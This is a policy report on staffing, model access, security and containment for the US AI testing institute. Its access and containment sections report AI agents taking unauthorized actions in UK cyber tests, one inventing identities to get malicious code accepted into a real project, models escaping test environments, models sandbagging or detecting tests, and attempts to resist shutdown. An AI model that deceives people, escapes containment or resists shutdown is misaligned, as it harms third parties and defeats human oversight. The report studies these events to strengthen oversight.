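Federal law offers several other routes, but most solve only one problem. Some speed up hiring without changing pay, and others bring in people the institute can't keep. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examined three ways to bring in outside experts during a crisis: staff loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, expert appointments, and Schedule A (a form of excepted service). The table adds the main alternatives.

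| Route | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Hiring without the usual ranking of applicants, where there is a severe shortage or critical need | Does not raise pay |
| Senior scientific posts | Pay above the ordinary scale for senior researchers | Few posts; still capped |
| Excepted service, including Schedule A | Hiring outside the standard competition | Pay depends on the particular authority; under Schedule A no other employer shares the cost |
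| Intergovernmental Personnel Act loans | Staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, with the cost shared | Excludes for-profit companies; normally two years, four at most |
| Details from other agencies | Cleared federal staff, sometimes at no charge | The home agency can recall them |
| Expert and consultant appointments | Short-term help from people in private companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
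| Fellowships | Visiting researchers for a set project | Temporary, and tied to an annual or twice-yearly cycle |
| US Tech Force | Technologists on terms of about two years | Mostly people early in their careers |

Academics on loan from universities suit the institute best. A professor of microbiology or statistics can keep a permanent post and salary while helping to design a test, and doesn't usually hold shares in an AI developer. But a loan ends just as the person has learned how the institute works, so each project also needs a permanent employee who can take it over.

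The Institute for Law & AI suggests letting companies lend staff in the same way, with safeguards against undue influence. That might make sense in an emergency, when the only people who understand a model work for its developer. It would be a bad arrangement for routine testing, because a borrowed engineer would see unreleased models from their employer's rivals and then go back to that employer.

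The expert and consultant rule forbids using consultants for work that regular employees do. The institute's regular employees run evaluations, so hiring a consultant to help run one may break the rule. The risk is lower for jobs that nobody on the staff can do, such as checking a test on an unusual industrial control system.

Fellowships already exist on a small scale. The Applied Systems team takes part in a research associateship program run by the National Academies. NIST still listed the program at the end of September, when the team was not hiring. The program is a useful way to bring in people who study measurement, but it takes applications only in February and August.

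The US Tech Force, which the government's personnel office announced in December 2025, could supply software engineers to build test environments, but is less likely to supply people who have spent ten years breaking into networks. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) recommends authorizing the program and adding a reserve whose members would keep their private careers. The think tank, which supports President Trump's agenda, also wants higher pay for technical staff and more excepted-service hiring. The last two ideas are close to proposals from the Federation of American Scientists, so hiring reform may be one of the easier measures to pass in a divided government.

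The Institute for Law & AI also favors a reserve of specialists. Reservists would have clearances in advance, train together regularly and serve briefly in a crisis, with job protection like that of military reservists. The Institute argues mainly that the government can't afford to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries, and adds that the most current knowledge is usually outside government. A reserve would help the US institute when two important models arrived in the same week. It couldn't replace the permanent staff, since somebody has to maintain the tests between emergencies. Reservists who worked for developers would also have to stay away from competitors' models.

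Even the expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months, the Institute for Law & AI found, and hiring managers often can't judge technical applicants. UK AISI has a better way to assess them. For technical jobs, it asks for a résumé and a short statement, sets one or two skills tests such as a take-home coding exercise, and then holds two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. The US institute's own engineers could set and grade similar tests, though this would take some of their time.

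### Departures, directors and the hiring stop

The institute first lost staff under the Trump administration in February 2025, when Elizabeth Kelly, its founding director, left. Reports followed that NIST was about to lay off large numbers of recent hires, a group that included nearly everyone at the institute because it was barely a year old. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that the layoffs would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security.

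He was reacting to cuts that nobody had confirmed, and the institute survived. But a threat of layoffs can do damage even if no one is laid off, because the people with the best outside offers can leave first, and they are often the people a testing institute most needs.

Collin Burns's removal in April 2026 sent a similar message to potential recruits. Press accounts generally say the administration fired him after four days. The Commerce Department gave a milder account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose Chris Fall instead, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. Either way, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the government's most important AI testing job and lost it within days.

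Quartz reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason when Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman, NIST's director, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks," but more than four months later it has not done so.

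Either the post was always temporary and the department had three months to find a successor but failed, or the institute lost a second director for reasons nobody has explained. Neither would reassure a candidate who wants to know who will be in charge next year.

UK AISI has also had changes at the top. Adam Beaumont was leading it as interim director in May, and Geoffrey Irving had left his post as chief scientist by late November. But in August the British government appointed Henry de Zoete as director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes him as an experienced government adviser on AI who played a key part in setting up the institute. The American institute also loses people, but its bigger problem is the lack of permanent replacements.

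Earlier in 2026 the US institute was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, and computational and structural biologists, according to ExecutiveGov. By 30 September, NIST's careers page listed each team as not hiring.

NIST gives no explanation. The most likely reason is money, since fiscal 2026, the last year the modernization loan covered, ended on the same day. The loan could pay for roughly 14 people at IFP's average cost. The political uncertainty and the lack of a permanent director to choose senior staff may also have contributed.

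A hiring stop doesn't by itself prove decline. UK AISI also had no technical vacancies in late November, but it had advertised technical jobs in July and August and already had a much larger staff. If the stop at the US institute lasts, ordinary departures will gradually empty its smaller teams. NIST should at least let each team replace people who leave, which the existing budget would cover.

The halt to its model assessments may also make recruiting harder. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and few will accept lower pay to write reports that officials keep private. UK AISI also withholds much of its research, but it publishes enough that outside experts know its people and cite their results. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model.

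### Recruiting from the companies under test

Many of the people best able to test a frontier model have helped build one. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a think tank, says expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked for a developer would exclude much of the talent. If Burns lost his post over his ties to Anthropic, the administration disqualified him for a conflict of interest that is common and manageable.

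Testers hired from AI companies can have conflicts of interest. A tester who owns shares in a company could profit from a favorable result, or from a bad result for a rival. One who hopes to return to the company may hesitate to embarrass it. Testers may also give former colleagues the benefit of the doubt without anyone noticing.

Divestment, or selling the shares, deals with the first problem. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. Each dollar of stock he gave up could have grown to as much as $225 over that period, though dilution from new investors' shares would have reduced that. Hogarth told the New York Times that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all."

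Few engineers will make that sacrifice for a two-year job. Many also hold unvested stock options or shares, which they may be unable to sell and would have to give up. The Institute for Law & AI notes that restrictions on later work can outlast a short period of service, which makes the job even less attractive.

The less burdensome remedy is recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect a particular company. A federal criminal law bars employees from working on matters that would affect their finances. Ethics rules generally bar new employees from working on matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency allows an exception. An engineer from OpenAI who no longer holds shares in the company could spend that year testing models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

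Recusal works badly for staff who still own shares in an AI company. When the institute compares rival companies' models, a shareholder in one of them has a financial interest in every score. Recusal also weakens small teams. If one of three hackers has to sit out a test, the institute loses a third of its cybersecurity capacity until the test ends.

The institute should therefore require anyone who runs or grades tests of frontier models to sell their shares in AI developers. Staff who have sold their shares but recently worked for a developer should be recused from work involving that company. Engineers who build general software could keep more of their investments if they never see test results. Neither divestment nor recusal removes loyalty or the hope of a future job, so a second person without ties to the company should check important grades. The institute could also publish how many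 of its staff came from each developer, which would show outsiders whether most testers came from one company while protecting individuals' privacy.

### Citizenship and clearances

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, although its nontechnical staff must meet stricter civil-service rules. A large share of the AI experts working in America are not citizens, so the US institute's citizenship rule excludes many qualified people who already live near its San Francisco office.

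NIST couldn't simply drop the citizenship requirement, because federal rules reserve most civil-service jobs for citizens. But it could fund university researchers, including noncitizens, to work on problems that don't require secret information or unreleased models. Examples include developing better statistics for repeated tests and new tasks for open-weight models.

Only citizens can get clearances, which narrows the field again. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. If the institute starts the clearance process only after a six-month hiring procedure, a new biologist could wait 18 months before seeing a classified test. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage some candidates, especially those from Silicon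 Valley.

Britain's vetting system also delays and excludes some candidates. According to UK AISI's careers page, the middle levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, though its August advertisement specified five. The highest level usually requires ten. But vetting varies by job, and some jobs need none, so a foreign engineer can begin useful work while colleagues handle secret material.

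The US institute could copy that part without changing its citizenship rule. It should decide which posts need a clearance, begin background investigations as soon as a candidate accepts the job, and honor other agencies' clearances. While they wait, new staff could build and run unclassified tests, which make up most of the institute's mandate. The institute has to recruit the few people who need the highest clearance at least a year before it expects to use them, so a cyber or biology specialist needed for classified work in early 2028 should have an offer by the end of 2026.

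## Obtaining access to the models

Even a fully staffed institute can test only the models that developers let it access. Developers can offer anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model, and the level of access determines which questions the testers can answer. No federal law requires a minimum level of access. The institute relies on voluntary agreements, and Executive Order 14409 created a second voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities.

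The word "access" can be misleading. In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running it inside a government system, or using it to check the security of classified networks. Some of that is ordinary use, and an agency can use a model every day without learning how dangerous it would be in other hands.

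### From a customer account to the weights

At the lowest level of access, testers use the same website or API as customers. They can find out what an ordinary person could get from the model with its safeguards on, and whether known jailbreaks work. This adds almost no risk for the developer, which already sells the same access to the public. But the results arrive too late to influence the release, and refusals hide what the model can do. The developer may also be able to read the testers' prompts, which rules out secret questions.

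A pre-release version lets testers investigate the same questions while the answers can still affect the launch. Several versions are better than one because they show how quickly an ability is growing. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its models at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The main risk to the developer is a leak that reveals upcoming models to competitors. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the government's confidentiality terms carefully before giving early access.

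A reduced-safeguard model lets testers measure abilities that refusals would hide, and they can compare it with the public version to see how much the safeguards help. Suppose the reduced-safeguard version answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions and the public version answers five. The model is dangerous without its safeguards, which block most of the dangerous answers, so the developer should worry most about jailbreaks.

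The risk at this level is that the tests themselves cause harm. In UK AISI cyber tests that Ticong describes, the testers switched off the provider's safeguards and allowed internet access. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations.

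Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary of it. Testers who can read the original have a better chance of telling whether a model can't do a task, is deliberately underperforming, or has detected the test and changed its behavior. The reasoning is often the best available clue to how the model reached its answer, though it is not a complete record. Developers guard it because a rival could train a cheaper model on it.

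Outsiders who can't see the reasoning must also take more of a company's safety results on trust. OpenAI reported that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as the earlier Sol model. To check a sample of those flags, a tester would need access to the records behind them.

Testers can learn more if they are also allowed to fine-tune the model, which means training it on new examples that change its weights slightly. They can then see how little training removes the safeguards, or whether training brings out an ability that prompting missed. This matters most for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because anyone who downloads it could fine-tune it too. Testers can fine-tune the model on the company's computers, so they don't need a copy of the weights. But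 fine-tuning can produce a more dangerous model, which somebody must guard and then delete.

Testers who have the weights can run the model in a classified building without the company seeing their questions. They can also study its internal activity, for example to look for a backdoor. This level of access is by far the riskiest for the developer, because anyone who stole the weights would have the whole product. Developers of open-weight models have already accepted that risk, so the institute can download and examine those models without permission.

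For a routine test before release, the institute should have access to a version of the model with reduced safeguards and to its visible reasoning. The institute should ask to retrain a model when its results come close to a dangerous threshold, or when the developer intends to release the weights. It should ask for a closed model's weights only when it can't run a classified test any other way. At every level of access, it also needs records of how the company trained and tested the model, so it doesn't waste time rediscovering what the company already knows.

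### Testing without exchanging secrets

The institute has an agreement with OpenMined on testing models without revealing confidential data. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops software for analyzing data without handing it over. A developer doesn't want the government to hold its weights, and the government may not want the developer to read its test questions. The NNSA and Anthropic got around a similar problem by using artificial prompts, but those only approximate the real material.

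One established technical solution is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. It works in four steps:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and score the answers.
2. Each loads its own material in encrypted form.
3. The chip issues a signed statement showing exactly which program it is running. Both parties check the statement before they release their decryption keys.
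4. The program runs the test and lets out only the results that both agreed to share, such as a total score.

This technique works well for a fixed set of questions with clear answers. It works less well for agents, because testers need to read the long record of what an agent did, and that record can reveal both the task and the workings of the model. For classified questions, security officials would have to trust a commercial chip to keep the questions secret, and researchers have broken into enclaves before. The technique could let the institute run many ordinary tests without holding the weights, but the institute would still need a secure government facility.

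### What is public about the company agreements

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't require anyone to tell the public about the testing and didn't include every frontier developer. Even after Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, the announced partners did not include Meta.

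NIST says the 2026 agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterward and joint research. It also says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which is good evidence that the practice is common but doesn't show that the agreements require it. According to NIST, the government and the companies share information under the agreements, and companies improve their products voluntarily in response, so a company can choose not to act on a worrying result.

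Microsoft gives a little more detail about its own agreement, under which it and NIST are to develop shared test methods, datasets and procedures for probing unexpected behavior and misuse. Its parallel agreement with UK AISI covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. Microsoft says it will work with both institutes to test its frontier models, but it doesn't say how early the institutes will get access or how complete that access will be.

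The published accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the agreements:

- how many days before release a developer must supply a model
- whether testers can read the reasoning or retrain the model
- whether the developer must report changes made after the test
- who may see the results, and whether the developer can object to publication
- how either party can end the agreement

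Even the announcement didn't stay up for long. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report carried by ARY News, describes how the link first produced an error message and then redirected to the institute's home page. The institute could publish a standard agreement with the trade secrets removed. The items in this list would tell a competitor very little.

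### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June 2026 covers a narrower subject than the company agreements. Its section on frontier models deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

Under the White House text, the NSA director decides which models are covered, using the classified benchmark that the NSA builds with the Treasury and CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a company may not learn why its model did or didn't qualify.

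The order then tells the same agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, developers could ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners, who would get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

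The government would get access up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to trusted partners. News reports often wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release, but a developer might give partners a model months before the public gets it, or never release it publicly. Giving the government access before the partners is sensible because a model can leak or cause damage as soon as outsiders have it. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms of the order.

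The section ends with a statement that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that the label itself "isn't voluntary at all," as Breaking Defense (2026) reports. The NSA applies the label using a benchmark that the developer can't see or contest, and the developer can decline only the next step, which is handing over access.

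He is right about models already on the market, which the NSA can test like any other customer, but less convincing about unreleased ones, because the NSA can't benchmark a model it doesn't have. The label also carries no penalty in the text. Its only other use there is in a provision for CISA to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models for their own defense where appropriate.

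The order gives developers little protection if their secrets leak. It calls for terms on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on whatever contract it had signed or on other laws. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

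### The framework nobody has published

The White House says it finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those companies and Meta had yet to see the details before a meeting on 4 August. Both reports can be right if the three companies had seen only the draft.

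Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended the meeting (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Axios cited three sources who said that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. CBS News confirmed that the framework was still secret on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and the White House has never published it.

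The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. There is a good case for hiding the threshold, since a foreign developer could learn from it what the United States considers dangerous. An official told Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast something to everyone just because it is unclassified. But publishing rules on how long officials may keep a model, or who is liable for a leak, would help a smaller developer decide whether to take part, without helping an attacker.

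The best-supported detail of the White House's AI vetting plan is that it excludes open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, and Defense One later reported that the White House had told major developers the same. On the day it told them, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to be the world's preferred choice (*Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, Nextgov, 2026).

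Excluding American developers' open models is a mistake, even though open models are less capable than the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, and the NSA can download them once they appear. The exclusion makes less difference for Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit their models before release anyway. Because nobody can recall published weights, the government has more reason to test an open model early if it might pass the threshold. While the exclusion lasts, the institute should ask for such models under its own agreements.

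Nobody has shown that the framework is working. In late August, Kosiba described many conversations with companies, but he did not name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Semafor reported that the framework was likely to resemble the evaluations already under way. Those include the government's work with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google's early delivery of 3.5 Flash Cyber that month. If the framework does resemble them, it may have added little to what companies were already doing.

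### A compulsory alternative

The Gottheimer-Lawler bill, introduced on 10 November as the American AI Security Act, would make NSA review compulsory. The Commerce Department would write the rules. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to supply the model along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

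The table compares the bill with the two voluntary arrangements.

| | Company agreements | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary; five developers announced | Voluntary; participants not public | Compulsory for covered models |
| Subjects | National-security risks generally | Hacking | Hacking and chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
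| Time for review | Not public | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| Changes after the test | Later tests possible; terms not public | No stated rule | New review before deploying a substantially modified model |
| If testers find a danger | Developer decides what to do | Developer decides what to do | Developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations |
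| If the government is late | Developer can release | Developer can release | Developer can release |

The provision in the last row is one of the bill's better features. Without it, an understaffed NSA could block a model by not finishing the review. If five developers each submitted four models a year, the NSA would have an average of 1.6 reviews in progress, or 3.3 if it used every extension. Substantial modifications would add more reviews, perhaps many more, depending on how Commerce defined the term.

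But a deadline also lets dangerous models through when the government is slow. It works only if Congress pays for enough testers and the clock doesn't start until the NSA has a working model and the necessary records. Otherwise, a company could send its notice on time but the model three weeks later.

Gottheimer argues that outside evaluators lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. His argument supports a government test but not necessarily a government veto, and the bill includes both. The bill went to two House committees and, like the other pending bills, will expire on 3 January.

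### When a company withholds, delays or changes a model

Anthropic gave the clearest recent example of a company withholding a model under a voluntary system when it launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting UK AISI test it first. It did give access to similar American organizations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The Cabinet Office replied that Anthropic and UK AISI still worked closely together, and that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Later in September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would both keep new models from the British institute.

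Anthropic has not explained its decision. British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American companies, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organizations. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 was similarly restricted and UK AISI still tested it. The institute had also published its embarrassing findings about Mythos 5 only weeks before. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, but any tester that depends on a company's goodwill could reasonably wonder whether it was, and might soften its next report.

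The US institute is in a stronger position because its government has other ways to put pressure on companies. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. The same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. Developers that have seen these actions will be more hesitant to refuse a test.

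Pressure of this kind is a poor substitute for a rule, however, because it leaves unclear which version of a model the company must supply and how early. It may also make companies less candid, because they could fear that whatever they show the testers will lead to the next restriction. The June controls also hurt the government's own work, as parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

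Delaying access can do nearly as much damage as refusing it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in early June, about two months after the company announced the model. CISA may have wanted the model more for defense than for testing, but a late start has the same effect. A tester who gets a model three days before launch has time to run automated questions but not to investigate a strange result.

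A company can also cooperate fully and then change the model. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and a newer version of it in May. The newer version completed a simulated network attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but even one success shows that the model can do it. Both versions had the same product name, but anyone relying on the April result would have missed this ability.

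The institute could reduce all three problems without a new law. Its agreements should set a minimum period of access and require the developer to identify the exact version it supplied. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, would let the developer prove later whether it released that same version. Changes to safeguards need a separate record because they can alter what a user gets without changing the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, share one underlying model but block different kinds of work. After a substantial change, testers could rerun a short set of tasks and do a full evaluation only if the scores changed.

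The institute could also publish a list of major releases showing which models it received in advance and when. Congress and customers could then see whether a developer had refused access or provided it late, and the list would not reveal any test results.

These steps still wouldn't help with a developer that refuses to sign an agreement. Compulsory access would, and it would also stop a cautious company from losing time to a rival that skips the test. The usual objection is that companies would then supply only the legal minimum. This is a real drawback, because a law can more easily make a company supply a model than make its engineers helpful, and voluntary cooperation has sometimes been extensive. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government testers private configurations, internal security information and data from its classifiers, and that the testers' findings led it to change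 its defenses.

Requiring access but not approval would be a better compromise than either the present system or Gottheimer's bill. The largest developers would have to give testers a version of each model with reduced safeguards and visible reasoning for a fixed minimum period before giving the model to outsiders. After that, they could release it whatever the testers found. Deeper access, such as to the model's weights or to retrain it, would still require the developer's agreement. The government would have no automatic way to stop a dangerous release, which supporters of the bill will see as the main defect. But officials have already shown they can restrict a model under other powers. Given the administration's fight with Anthropic, a standing veto over releases would also be easy to misuse.

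### Models that stay inside the company

All of these arrangements work best when a company plans to release a model. But developers also use new models internally to write code and do research, sometimes long before release, and a model can cause harm during that time. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases reported by Anthropic in which Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and into other organizations' systems. Each incident began during the company's own testing, so a check before public release could have come too late.

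The institute has tested some models that remained unreleased, and the June order lets developers ask about models still under development. But the order's 30-day period starts only if a company plans to release the model to trusted partners. The American AI Security Act would have the same gap unless Commerce's rules counted internal use as deployment.

Another approach is to require companies to report dangers they discover. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of designated models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities or incidents. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts to resist shutdown, theft of weights, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful ones. For the most serious cases, Commerce would have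 48 hours to notify congressional leaders. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that the October guidance from the institute, the NSA and CISA also asks companies to share incidents and near misses, but only voluntarily.

Reporting requires few resources and doesn't depend on a release date. But a company can report only what it notices, and it has little reason to look hard for something it would have to disclose.

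Evaluators embedded in AI companies could notice more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." Anthropic planned to give them desks, badges and company laptops, and Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI, according to an Associated Press report published by New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. This access would help most with the questions that short tests are worst at answering, such as how staff respond when a model misbehaves. But the evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, and probably without security clearances.

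The government should add a regular test of each developer's most capable internal model, whether or not the company plans to release it. Quarterly tests at five companies would add 20 a year. The institute completed a little over 40 evaluations between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month, so the new tests would nearly double its workload. Two short tests a year at each company would be a more realistic start, with an extra one whenever a company reported a sharp rise in its model's abilities. Developers would be reluctant because the results would show how far their secret research had progressed. They would probably agree only if they trusted the institute to keep the models and the results secure.

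## Providing secure computers and containing the models

Once a developer has agreed to a test, someone has to provide computers that protect the model's weights and the test questions from theft. Those computers must also stop the model from acting on anything outside the test, which UK AISI's computers failed to do in July 2026.

### Three places to run a test

The simplest arrangement is to test through an interface. The model stays on the developer's machines, and the testers send it prompts over the internet. If the model is an agent, its commands can run on the testers' side, so the testers may have to contain it even though they never hold the weights. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes British software that does this by running each action in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach.

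Testers can instead work at the developer's premises on company machines disconnected from outside networks. There they can study the model's internal activity or retrain it without the weights leaving the building. But the company controls the machines that process the test questions, and few company offices have rooms approved for classified work. Companies also have different equipment, which makes their models harder to compare.

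In the third arrangement, the developer gives the government a copy of the weights to run on its own machines.

| | Secrecy of the weights | Secrecy of the test | Depth of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines, through an interface | Best, since no copy leaves the company | Weak, since the company can usually record the prompts | Answers, plus reasoning and retraining if the developer allows them |
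| Developer's premises | Good, though outsiders work close to the weights | Moderate | Internal activity and retraining as well |
| Government machines | Only as good as the government's security | Best | Everything, for as long as the testers keep the copy |

The government needs its own computers mainly for classified tests, so it could begin with open-weight models, whose weights are already public. The site would then have to protect only the test questions. With a few servers in an existing classified building, the institute could test the latest Chinese open-weight models on secret weapons questions without waiting for a new facility.

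### How secure the site must be

RAND, a research organization, set out five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a site should be able to stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making a modest or untargeted attempt
3. criminal gangs and dishonest insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. the operations that those states treat as top priorities

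The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants level 5 security for the core of its proposed facility, partly because tests that use nuclear weapons data would make the site a more attractive target. FAS also cites the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which judged that neither existing data centers nor the AI companies' own labs could stop a foreign government from stealing model weights.

Gladstone's judgment partly undercuts the case for level 5. If developers can't stop a determined state, its spies can steal a company's weights from the company itself, however well the government guards its copy. For a single model, it might be enough for the government's site to be at least as hard to steal from as the developer's. The higher standard makes sense when one building holds several rivals' models, some without safeguards, alongside classified weapons questions, because no developer has all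 of that in one place.

The FAS plan therefore limits level 5 to an air-gapped core, which has no connection to outside networks. Less sensitive tests would run on computers at the Energy Department's laboratories. In August NIST signed an agreement on AI work with the department's Office of Science, Executive Gov reported. The office oversees laboratories that do mostly open research, such as Oak Ridge and Argonne. The weapons laboratories, which have the main classified computers, belong to the NNSA, so the institute would probably need a second agreement to use them.

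### How many processors it needs

FAS puts the size of the facility at 128 to 512 advanced processors, a range it takes from other researchers. Meta used 16,000 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, but running a model takes far less computing than training one.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If each processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, the model needs at least 13 processors. That leaves only 40 gigabytes for working memory, which holds data on what the model has read and written so far, and long agent runs need much more. Processors usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic allotment for one copy is two servers, which leaves 280 gigabytes free.

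| Model of one trillion weights | Processors per copy | Copies on 128 | Copies on 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight, 80-gigabyte processors | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| Two bytes per weight, 80-gigabyte processors | 32 | 4 | 16 |
| One byte per weight, 192-gigabyte processors | 8 | 16 | 64 |

Suppose a hacking test needs 122 runs of 20 hours each, and each copy of the model handles one run at a time. Eight copies would take 16 rounds, or about 13 days. That is a large part of the 30 days the June order allows, for only one test of one model. With 32 copies, the same test would take just over three days. A copy can often handle several runs at once, which would shorten both times, but testers also need to run an older model for comparison, which adds time.

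Retraining needs much more memory. A common method of retraining every weight uses about 16 bytes per weight, which would fill 200 of the 80-gigabyte processors for this model. A site with 128 processors couldn't use that method, but it could use methods that adjust only a small share of the weights.

The lower FAS figure is therefore enough to run one large model at a time. The upper figure would let the institute test two developers' models in the same week or fully retrain one. Developers rarely disclose the size of their models, so the institute should ask them privately before it chooses a figure.

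### Why construction has to start early

FAS calls the secure core a long-lead item. On its schedule, construction would begin in the first half of 2028 if the decision were made in January 2027. Designers would first have to work out how to reach level 5, since Gladstone found no existing site that does. Security officials would also have to approve the finished building before it could hold classified material.

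Emergency money can't do much to shorten these steps once a dangerous model appears. FAS warns that if the institute held closed models' weights without a secure site, the risk of theft would be unacceptable. The early design work should settle the power supply and security. The institute should buy the processors last, because they go out of date much faster than the building.

An air gap would also stop a model from reaching the outside world. UK AISI's testers had deliberately connected their models to it.

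### UK AISI's July 2026 incident

The British testers were comparing an old and a new cyber range, simulated networks on which an agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Testing with a live connection and without the developers' cyber safeguards was common at the time.

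The table combines the testers' figures with one from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports that nine Mythos 5 runs were involved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

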